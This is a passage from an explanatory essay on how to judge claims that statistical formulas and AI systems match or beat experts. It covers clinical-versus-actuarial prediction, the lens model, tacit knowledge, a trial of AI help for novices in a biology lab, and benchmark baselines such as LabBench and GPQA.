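The experts in these studies knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The formula still predicted job performance clearly better, and that is what employers mostly want to predict. Its advantage is less certain for other outcomes. When Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance for applying a formula to new people, the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not predict either one better.

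### Why a copy of the judge can beat the judge

Egon Brunswik pictured a judge as seeing an outcome only through a set of imperfect clues, or cues, as if through a lens. In 1964 the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically, and Ledyard Tucker put their result into the form researchers still use. This lens model equation splits a judge's accuracy into parts, which helps explain how a formula can outperform a judge without any knowledge the judge lacks.

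Suppose a judge rates many cases from the same numerical cues. A researcher fits one linear formula, a weighted sum of the cues, to the real outcomes. The researcher then fits another linear formula to the judge's ratings, and this serves as a model of the judge. The equation is

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- *r* is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the real outcomes.
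- *Re* is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula's predictions of them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues (the *e* stands for environment).
- *Rs* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's predictions of them. It measures how consistently the judge applies a linear policy (the *s* stands for subject).
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It measures how well the judge's typical weighting of the cues matches the right one.
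- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the usual policy in the right direction.

The equation follows from a property of regression, the method that fits the formulas. Each outcome is the sum of a formula's prediction and a remainder, and so is each rating. Regression makes the remainders uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with both formulas' predictions. The correlation between ratings and outcomes can then come only from correlation between the two sets of predictions and between the two sets of remainders. When outcomes and ratings are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have standard deviations of *Re* and *Rs*, so they contribute G·Re·Rs, and the remainders contribute the rest.

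Suppose a judge has *G* = 0.9, *Re* = 0.8, *Rs* = 0.7 and *C* = 0. This judge weights the cues almost correctly but applies the weights inconsistently, perhaps because of tiredness or the influence of the previous case. The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. A model of the judge applies the same weights consistently, so *Rs* becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The best linear formula would reach 0.80. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from consistency, and better weights add only 0.08.

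A judge's inconsistency could in principle be insight, if the departures from policy responded to something real. For this judge to match the model, *C* would have to be about 0.50. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, found an average of about 0.08 across 49 judgment tasks from 31 studies.

The typical gain from replacing judges with their models is much smaller than in the example. Kaufmann and colleagues put the judges' average accuracy at 0.39 and their models' at 0.46, a gain of 0.07. They also report a gain of 0.23 after correcting for measurement error, but this compares the models' corrected accuracy, 0.62, with the judges' uncorrected accuracy. Compared with the judges' corrected accuracy of 0.45, the gain would be 0.17. Experts did no better overall than students (0.37 versus 0.40), although only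 one of the studies gave both groups the same tasks.

### Models of clinicians, and equal weights

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) studied the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from their scores on a long personality questionnaire, judging how likely each patient was to be psychotic (out of touch with reality) rather than neurotic (distressed but in touch with it). Goldberg got the ratings from Meehl, who had picked the task because clinicians believed the answer lay in complicated patterns of scores. If they were right, a simple weighted sum of the scores should have done badly.

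| Predictor | Correlation with the hospital's diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Simple formula (three scores added, two subtracted) | 0.44 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to these patients | 0.46 |

The models were more accurate than the clinicians in 26 of the 29 cases, though usually by a small margin. They also tended to be more accurate when Goldberg built them from a small set of patients and tested them on others. The typical clinician had a *G* of 0.68 and an *Rs* of 0.77, and *Re* was 0.46, so the linear part of the equation comes to about 0.24. The clinician's *C* of 0.08 added a little to that, but it would have had to be about 0.13 to match the model's accuracy.

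Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings improved accuracy more than modelling a single clinician did, since individual lapses partly cancel out. But both the average and the best clinician still fell well short of the simple formula. The best of 29 people drawn at random from a profession would be near its 97th percentile, by the calculation in the opening section. These 29 weren't drawn at random, but the formula did beat a fairly demanding comparison group on this one task. However, the patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and at three of them the clinician who happened to do best there was more accurate than the formula.

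The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), showed that the weights in a linear model often hardly matter. He calls a model "improper" when its weights come from something other than the best statistical fit, such as equal weights or weights inferred from a judge's own ratings. He wanted to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate their graduate students, using each student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the professors' later ratings. A formula with statistically fitted weights reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to, and one that weighted the three measures equally reached 0.48.

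Equal weights can do this well because sensible weightings mostly produce similar scores. If two cues are unrelated and on the same scale, a sum that counts one of them twice correlates 0.95 with a sum that counts both once. Fitted weights, however, pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that fitting needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before it beats equal weights on new cases.

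The Oregon result is less certain than its fame suggests. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the committee's correlation of 0.19. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the formula's 0.48. The case for formulas rests on the many other studies with the same outcome.

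Dawes knew of one published exception to the rule that models of experts' judgments beat the experts themselves. Forty-three loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which ones would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg reanalysed the data and rescaled some very lopsided ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. Dawes and colleagues add that a formula fitted to real bankruptcies had reached 82% accuracy. The officers were good at this task, and the models' performance depended on how the ratios were scaled, so it is probably fair to call officers and models even.

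### Broken legs

Meehl himself raised the most famous objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the professor's doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the formula, seeing at once that the injury will probably keep him at home. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data.

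This is right about real broken legs, because anyone can see that a leg is broken and knows that it will keep someone from going out for the evening. An interviewer who senses hidden qualities in an applicant can be much less sure that the qualities exist or how they would affect the outcome. If the prediction is yes or no, overriding the formula helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. For example, if a formula gets 80 of 100 hypothetical cases right and an expert overrides it in 20, fixing 6 mistakes and creating 14, the expert ends up with 72 right.

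The evidence suggests that people override formulas too often for supposed exceptions like the broken leg. In a study that Dawes and colleagues describe, people had to pick which of two baseball players had won an award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used this rule less often, and both groups did worse than the rule alone. Dawes and colleagues note that researchers had tested whether people can improve on a formula in this way in only a few settings. Medical trials have since tested whether doctors improve an AI's advice or make it worse.

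Dawes also looked for broken legs in admissions. He told his colleagues at Oregon that a formula would screen out weak applicants before they saw the files. He then secretly sent them the files of any applicants below the cut-off who seemed to have some special strength. The committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission, and for each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. Because the test relied on the committee's own ratings, it shows only that the screen lost nobody the committee would have wanted.

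### Missing information, and who supplies the cues

Clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, so their further complaint that they were denied their usual information does not explain the results in general. In Pennsylvania, for example, parole interviewers met the prisoners face to face and read their files. Dawes and colleagues report that none of the interviewers' ratings predicted how prisoners did in their first year after release, with the highest correlation being 0.06. A formula that used only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules reached 0.22, which was still a poor prediction.

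The complaint has more force in medicine, where an examination can reveal something that nobody has yet turned into a number. Dawes and colleagues cite an intensive care study in which a specialist who had seen the patients predicted better than a standard severity score. But they note that a later version of the score did better than such doctors, which suggests that a formula can catch up once it includes the right information. In the few studies that compare diagnostic rules with doctors' own judgment, the rules have rarely been clearly better, and the differences probably come mostly from how readily each classifies a patient as healthy. A study of which is better in practice should therefore let doctors examine the patient, even if this breaks Meehl's rule that both get the same data.

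Another objection is that people have to choose the formula's variables. Dawes agrees, and thinks that experts are good at knowing what information to look for but poor at combining it. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was fatal at the time. Pathologists examined tissue samples, rated nine features of each and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long patients would live, but a statistical combination of the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival.

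The pathologists therefore deserve part of the credit for the formula's success in that study, because they decided what to look for and made the observations. Expert judgment also contributed to a 1941 scale that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale added up 30 items, many of which were psychiatric staff's own impressions of the patient. It correctly identified 85% of the patients who did not improve, while the staff's overall forecasts identified 49%.

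### Outcomes that nobody sees

A harder problem arises when experts' decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a university sees only the grades of those it admits. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined this "selective labels" problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using decisions by judges in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If an algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done if released. The judge may have noticed something in court that the records leave out.

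Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others, although their cases are similar. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were known. The algorithm then picked the riskiest of them to jail until the total jailed matched a stricter judge's total. If the remaining defendants cause less trouble than those the stricter judge released, the algorithm has chosen better. This comparison needs no guesses about people whom every judge would have jailed.

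They estimated that the algorithm could reduce offences by released defendants, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing offences. These figures come from a simulation that fills in some unseen outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants resemble released ones with similar records. The comparison of lenient and strict judges supports the direction of the result, but the exact sizes of the reductions are less certain.

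Selective labels can also make experts look worse than they are. The admissions committee had accepted all the students in Dawes's study. If it turned away everyone it rated poorly, the accepted students' ratings would fall in a narrow range and predict little, even if the committee had chosen well. This would affect the formula too, but probably less, because the committee had selected on its own overall rating and only partly on the formula's three cues. The problem is smaller in the Pennsylvania comparison, because the board released about 85% of the prisoners. Forecasting tournaments avoid it, because everyone predicts the same future events.

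### Experts who do no better than a coin

In web design, a machine may be able to outperform experts without being very skilled. Companies often run A/B tests, in which they randomly show each visitor one of two versions of a page to see which version leads more people to buy something or sign up. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 people with at least two years' experience of running such tests to pick the winner in 50 real ones, half won by the original page and half by the new version.

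The experts were right 48.5% of the time, and their confident answers were no more accurate than the rest. Taking the majority vote did not help, as it was right in 24 of the 50 tests. Flipping a coin for each test would beat that score about 56% of the time.

Averaging had helped Goldberg's clinicians because their errors were partly independent, but these experts tended to make the same errors. If *n* people's answers have an average correlation of ρ, together they are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent opinions. Dooskin estimated ρ at 0.54, which makes 15 experts equivalent to about 1.8. They had presumably all learned the same ideas about what makes a good web page. Their agreement alone would have made them look skilled, but those ideas did not predict what visitors would do.

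Dooskin also tested a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on 330 A/B tests. It did slightly better than chance overall, but on the tests with a statistically reliable winner, its lead over chance was too small to distinguish from luck. Its accuracy seemed to improve when it could skip tests on which its repeated answers disagreed, but tests held back from that analysis did not confirm the improvement. Dooskin works for a company that sells such predictions, and experts who perform at chance make the product look better, so an independent team should repeat the study. The experts also judged only 50 tests, so their true accuracy may be somewhat better or worse than chance. But if the result holds, a developer could truthfully announce that an AI had outperformed a panel of 15 experts even if the AI did only slightly better than chance.

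### Why nobody called the formulas experts

By the 1970s simple formulas had beaten professionals in fields including psychiatry, education and criminal justice. Yet hardly anyone called the formulas expert psychiatrists or parole officers, let alone superhuman ones. Resistance from the professions explains part of this. Dawes noticed that when both sides predicted poorly, psychologists tended to blame the formula's low score on the method, but blamed the judges' even lower score on the researchers' choice of judges.

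By the time people use a formula, much of the work is already done. Goldberg's formula separated psychotic from neurotic patients, but every patient in the study clearly had one condition or the other, and someone had already given them the questionnaire and scored it. The formula could not have recognised a patient whose symptoms came from a brain tumour, or treated anyone. The philosophers Bishop and Trout remark that a smart eight-year-old could do the calculations for some of these formulas, although discovering them takes expertise.

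Dawes and a colleague predicted whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Only two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did, so the formula classified 40 of the 42 couples correctly. The example includes no comparison with professionals, but this may well be better than a marriage counsellor would do after an hour's conversation. Still, it would be odd to call the formula an expert on marriage, since it can't help a couple stop arguing.

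Unlike these formulas, a language model can read a case file and pick out what matters, so it does some of the work that Dawes thought only people could do. But predicting better than these professionals on a single task still shows only that the system is more accurate from these data and on cases like these. That can be reason enough for a hospital or a parole board to use it. To show mastery of psychiatry, a system would also have to do well at interviewing, treating patients and recognizing unusual cases, which the prediction studies left to people.

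## Field studies and experiments on tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that practitioners use but have not put into words, or cannot. For example, they often struggle to explain how they conduct an interview or notice an unusual case. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up in the 1960s as "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which people can recognize among a million others without being able to say how. An AI system that has learned mostly from text could well lack tacit knowledge, and would then do better on written tests than in practice.

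### Copying a laser

In the early 1970s Harry Collins, then a sociology student in England, began following scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. A laboratory in Quebec had built the first one, and journals had published good descriptions of it. Nobody could dispute who had succeeded, because a working laser's beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

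Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were attempting to build the laser. Scientists who relied only on written sources ended up with something that looked like a laser but produced no beam. Everyone who succeeded had spent time in a laboratory that already had a working one.

*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) explains that one cause of failure was the length of a wire. The laser needs a sudden pulse of electricity from a capacitor, a device that stores charge. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so scientists who had only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, and then needed a long wire to reach the top of the laser. A long wire has a high inductance, which means it resists sudden changes in current, so the laser didn't work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the capacitor mounted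 upside down in a metal frame just above the laser. They copied the frame and so used a short wire, often without knowing that the length mattered.

The philosopher Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), doubts that this counts as knowledge. If nobody knew that the wire had to be short, the scientists were only copying an arrangement that happened to work. This seems true of some of them, and it makes the case less mysterious. A good photograph, or the sentence "keep this wire short", might have saved the other laboratories months of work. But nobody could write that sentence until someone had worked out that the wire was the problem, and until then someone who had read every published article would have built a laser that failed.

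### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge, such as the knowledge about the wire, could be written down, but nobody has done so, perhaps because experts keep secrets or don't realise what a newcomer needs to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, as in riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community and concerns what is appropriate in a given situation, such as where a greeting would be friendly and where it would be an insult or a joke.

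A text-trained system can acquire relational knowledge as soon as someone writes it down, and much of what was tacit about lasers in 1971 is now in print. Collins and Thorne point out that active research keeps producing more relational knowledge, so the system will tend to lag at the frontier of a science even if it has caught up everywhere else.

Reading will not give a system somatic knowledge, but a machine may be able to do the same tasks without it. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of lean. No person can ride by calculating this, but a robot with fast enough reactions might. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a real case from laboratory work, in which the company connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks.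 The model proposed experiments, the robots did the physical work, and the cost of making a protein fell by 40%.

Collins thinks robots that can ride bicycles show that a skill like cycling is less tacit than it seemed. Thornton objects that a robot's success doesn't change how a human cyclist knows how to ride. He is right about the cyclist, but when comparing performance, whether the machine can do the task matters more than whether it does it the way people do.

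Collins regards collective knowledge as the hardest kind for a machine to acquire, because people learn it by taking part in a community's life, much of which is conversation. But much of social life has also left traces in writing, and language models learn enough from these to choose a suitable tone for a letter of condolence. Experiments are needed to determine how much they miss.

### Talking like a physicist

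Collins has spent about 45 years among physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. He is not a physicist, but he learned to discuss the subject with them. He calls this interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a field without being able to practise it. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it.

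Collins tested his own interactional expertise by adapting Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered a set of technical questions in writing, and other physicists in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written which. The judges failed to identify the physicist, and those who made a definite choice picked Collins as the physicist. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports that he has now passed two such tests.

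Collins could not have built or run a detector, but specialists could not tell this from his answers. A question-and-answer exam can therefore fail to distinguish someone who can do the work from someone who has only learned to talk about it, even when the best people in the field mark it. A language model that matches physicists on such an exam has shown interactional expertise, a considerable achievement, but its contributory expertise needs a different test. How much the exam misses depends on the field and the questions. A long calculation would probably have exposed Collins's limits, and a lawyer who writes a sound contract in an exam has done part of the job.

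Collins and colleagues also provide some evidence of how well language models discuss physics. Two physicists marked ChatGPT 5.1's answers to five questions about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. The marks ranged from 6 to 10 out of 10, and averaged 7.0 from one physicist and 8.6 from the other.

The models did worse on a question based on an impossible premise. The researchers asked a panel of models to write a journal article announcing that the LIGO detector had observed a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two of the models noticed that a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the gravitational waves from such a pair would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. A physicist in the field would probably have noticed both problems. But the prompt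 told the models to write up the discovery, so the result may partly reflect their tendency to follow instructions. A fairer test would also have asked them whether the discovery was plausible.

### Recognising a fringe paper

Scientists have far too much to read, and part of their expertise is knowing what to ignore. In a survey published in 2014, Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper arguing that the standard type of detector could not work. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." They still recognised it as fringe science and decided not to follow it up.

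Their reasons had little to do with the equations. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had achieved little in science. The journal's authors mostly cited one another. The paper was written in the wrong style and resembled many earlier attacks on the theory of relativity. Collins added that physicists' training directs their attention towards some journals and away from others.

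Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking to one another in small groups that outsiders can't join. Language models learn from writing, so they miss these conversations. The paper's experiments with models didn't test this argument about how they learn. In spring 2025 Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 and a version of Claude, and all 18 correctly said no. Collins and Thorne expected this because the published evidence on vaccines is settled.

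Collins and Thorne also used the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on a variant that later models solved. They think the later models succeeded because people had by then written about the variant or corrected the models by hand, not because the models reasoned better. They invented a new variant, on which a panel of models and a panel of people gave very different answers, and predicted that the models would soon catch up on it too.

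The prediction makes their view hard to test with puzzles, since either better reasoning or more human writing could lead a model to succeed. Unsolved problems are more informative. According to OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 devised changes to a routine DNA procedure that made it 79 times more efficient. The model presumably drew on a great deal of human writing, but it could not have copied the answer. Collins and Thorne's claim that the cleverness is all in the human texts is therefore too strong, although their point about unwritten judgments could still be right.

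One reply is that a system with a search engine can look up some of the information the physicists relied on, such as the author's record and who cites whom. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text alone, but they argue that physicists would not trust a statistical measure of relevance because it would rule out every radical new idea. But the physicists' own criteria carry the same risk, since they could exclude a brilliant newcomer for being unknown. One physicist told Collins he knew about "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein".

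Another reply comes from Collins's own later work. He and his colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.1 ten fringe papers on each of two topics and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream physics. The physicists marked its answers at or near zero. This shows how easily someone could set up a misleading chatbot, but the model was following instructions. Without those instructions, it rejected several of the papers' ideas, such as a link between the fine-structure constant and the golden ratio. So the model can recognise fringe claims at least where physicists have written plenty about the subject, though a new paper from an unknown author would be a harder test.

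Even then, agreement with physicists would only show that a system shares their judgment. To find out whose judgment is better, researchers would need papers that physicists had dismissed or taken seriously before the claims were shown to be right or wrong. The system also could not have already read about those papers.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Collins's laser builders were trained scientists who lacked one piece of practical knowledge. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from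 its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Their only training covered safety and some general advice on using AI.

The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet alone. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. The main measure, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. The rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

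| Task | Succeeded with AI and the internet | Succeeded with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the last row, four people in the AI group finished, compared with five in the other group, so one more finisher in the AI group would have made the rates practically equal. The AI group did have higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

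The trial is good evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence about a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a difference if AI had doubled the odds of success.

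The result still surprised many experts, because the same models had done very well on written tests. According to a trial co-author's essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The AI group could use o3 from the first day.

These two results don't contradict each other. In the written test, o3 answered questions that experts had phrased, and its score was compared with theirs. In the trial, beginners had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, judge the reply and act on it themselves, and they were compared with other beginners. The trial would have been much more informative about expertise if it had included a third group of beginners who could exchange messages with a human virologist. If that group had also mostly failed, the low success rates would be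 evidence of the limits of advice by text, and would hardly count against the AI's expertise.

### Why the AI group did no better

In the AI group, 60 people got as far as asking for the materials to assemble DNA. By the original count, 56 of them asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. At first, tacit knowledge looked like the obvious explanation, since people seemed to have learned from the models what to do but to lack the manual skill to do it.

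Researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND then reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and published their reanalysis in November 2026 (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Many participants had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

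Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a workable one. The original count would have attributed only four failures to planning. Some of the 31 might have failed at the bench anyway, and people with sound plans may have been more careful workers in general, so 41% is probably an optimistic estimate of how the 31 would have done with workable plans. The reanalysis also covers only one task, which may have depended more on planning than others do.

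Choosing the pieces took only reading and reasoning, with no tacit knowledge, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice. This is consistent with o3 outscoring virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, where it answered about 44% of the questions correctly and the experts averaged about 22%. The questions were very hard, so o3 could be twice as accurate as the specialists and still be wrong more than half the time. An expert might catch many of those errors, but a beginner would have little chance of catching them.

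Some of the failures may also have come from the way people used the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did badly on poorly written questions. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment can convey as much as a long description. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) gives more direct evidence from biology problems solved entirely on a computer. Beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners without it, and on three of the four tests with expert scores they beat experts who had only the internet. Yet the models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so people were failing to get or accept answers that the models could give.

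In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only core task with enough successes to analyse. They may have needed to ask better questions, or they may have turned to the models more when they were stuck.

Tacit knowledge is still part of the explanation. Seventeen people had a workable plan and failed anyway, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Video lets a beginner watch someone's hands, much as Collins's visitors could see where the capacitor went. But the trial also showed that some practical skills are easier to pick up than experts suppose. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or AI.

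*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. It estimates that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, whereas diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years of practice. These estimates come from the experience of scientists at SecureBio, who study biological risks and have reason to warn against complacency. But the distinction is sensible and fits the cell-growing result. It also suggests that an AI adviser's inability to perform simple techniques itself may matter less than its judgment when an experiment fails for a new reason.

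Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time. If a model still gives wrong advice when an expert asks the question, the problem is the model's knowledge or reasoning. If it answers the expert correctly but misleads the beginner, the beginner's questions aren't drawing out what the model knows. If beginners fail even with written instructions that experts have checked, they lack something the instructions don't convey. For the DNA task, wrong advice and poor questions together probably caused more of the failures than poor manual skill did, though researchers can't fully separate the first two using the records.

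These failures occurred with models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled vague questions better. They compared only the models' advice, so while there is good reason to expect that beginners would do better with the newer models, only another trial could measure how much.

### Choosing the next experiment

Scientists learn to decide which experiment to run next mostly by working alongside other scientists. In machine learning, AI researchers call this skill research taste. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), published by the company Gamow Labs in September 2026, tests the skill using 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, the researchers gave an AI agent (a model that can work through files and use tools by itself) everything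 the laboratory had on record at the time and asked it to commit to the next step. They then graded its answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

The two best agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were better at reading past experiments than at planning new ones. On average they met 47% of the criteria that required them to say what something was, and 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

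There are only twenty tasks, and the 406 criteria amount to far fewer independent tests because those within a task largely depend on the same decision. Reilly and colleagues put the range of uncertainty for GPT-6 Astra at 34% to 48%, and each agent attempted each task only once. The researchers had also reworked any task that an AI solved too easily, so the scores reflect performance on hard decisions. Agents might do much better on everyday ones.

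Reilly and colleagues also added a one-sentence hint to five tasks in which every agent had got the main decision wrong. With the hints, GPT-6 Astra got all five decisions right. On the task where the hint was to "rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", its score rose from 20% to 75%. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. That seems correct for knowledge of biology. But the hint also told the model which consideration should come first, and knowing that is a large part of what a senior scientist contributes.

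It is less clear that the laboratory's decision is a fair answer key. Biologists checked every task, and some of the decisions are easy to defend from the evidence. For example, in one case all five agents chose a result that was better on one measure and overlooked a sign in the same data that the procedure had partly failed. Other decisions may have depended more on the budget, the available equipment or the habits of the person in charge. The laboratory usually ran only the experiment it chose, so nobody knows whether an agent's alternative would have taught it more. This is the selective labels problem, which also affects bail decisions.

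According to Gamow's announcement, only human experts can choose experiments reliably, but the announcement gives no human baseline. If independent biologists working from the same records also met about 41% of the criteria, the agents would be level with them, and the test would mostly measure how much scientists differ. If the biologists met 80%, the agents would be clearly behind.

OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) presents a benchmark of life-science tasks that experts wrote and reviewed, so the answers depend less on the habits of one laboratory. But when an answer key consists of experts' decisions, an agent that chose better experiments than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Such a test can show that a system has fallen short of experts or matched them, but not that it has surpassed them.

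Running the experiments removes the ceiling set by expert judgment. When GPT-5 worked with the robotic laboratory, its choices were judged by the cost of the protein, so no expert had to approve them. That setting favoured a machine because there was a single number to improve and the robots could keep trying. A biologist who has material for only one more experiment and must choose between several possible explanations faces a different problem, and LabBench's agents did worst on that kind.

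## Benchmark scores set against human baselines

Most benchmarks are exams in which an AI answers a fixed list of questions and a program compares its answers with a key. Few let the AI run experiments and see what happens. To call a score "expert level", someone has to give the same questions to qualified people and report how they did. Whether beating their score makes an AI better than experts depends on where the questions, the key and the human score came from.

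### GPQA and its experts

The best-known example is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues, mostly at New York University, released in late 2023. They wanted questions that specialists could answer but other clever people could not, even with a search engine. In one question, the test-taker must choose which of four energy differences is large enough to distinguish two short-lived quantum states.

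One of GPQA's makers describes how its questions were written and tested in a post published by NYU. An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer could then revise the question before a third expert tried it. Three skilled people from other fields also attempted each question, with web access and large bonuses for correct answers, and spent an average of over 35 minutes on it. The experts had doctorates or were working towards them. The project cost about $120,000, and pay averaged almost $100 an hour.

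The experts who checked the questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, they later described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives 65% + 0.25 × 35%, or about 74%. The skilled outsiders got 34%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. The gap between the experts and the outsiders is good evidence that the questions require specialist training. Ericsson's approach would require the best chemists to score higher than ordinary ones on a test of expert performance, and this gap does not show that they do.

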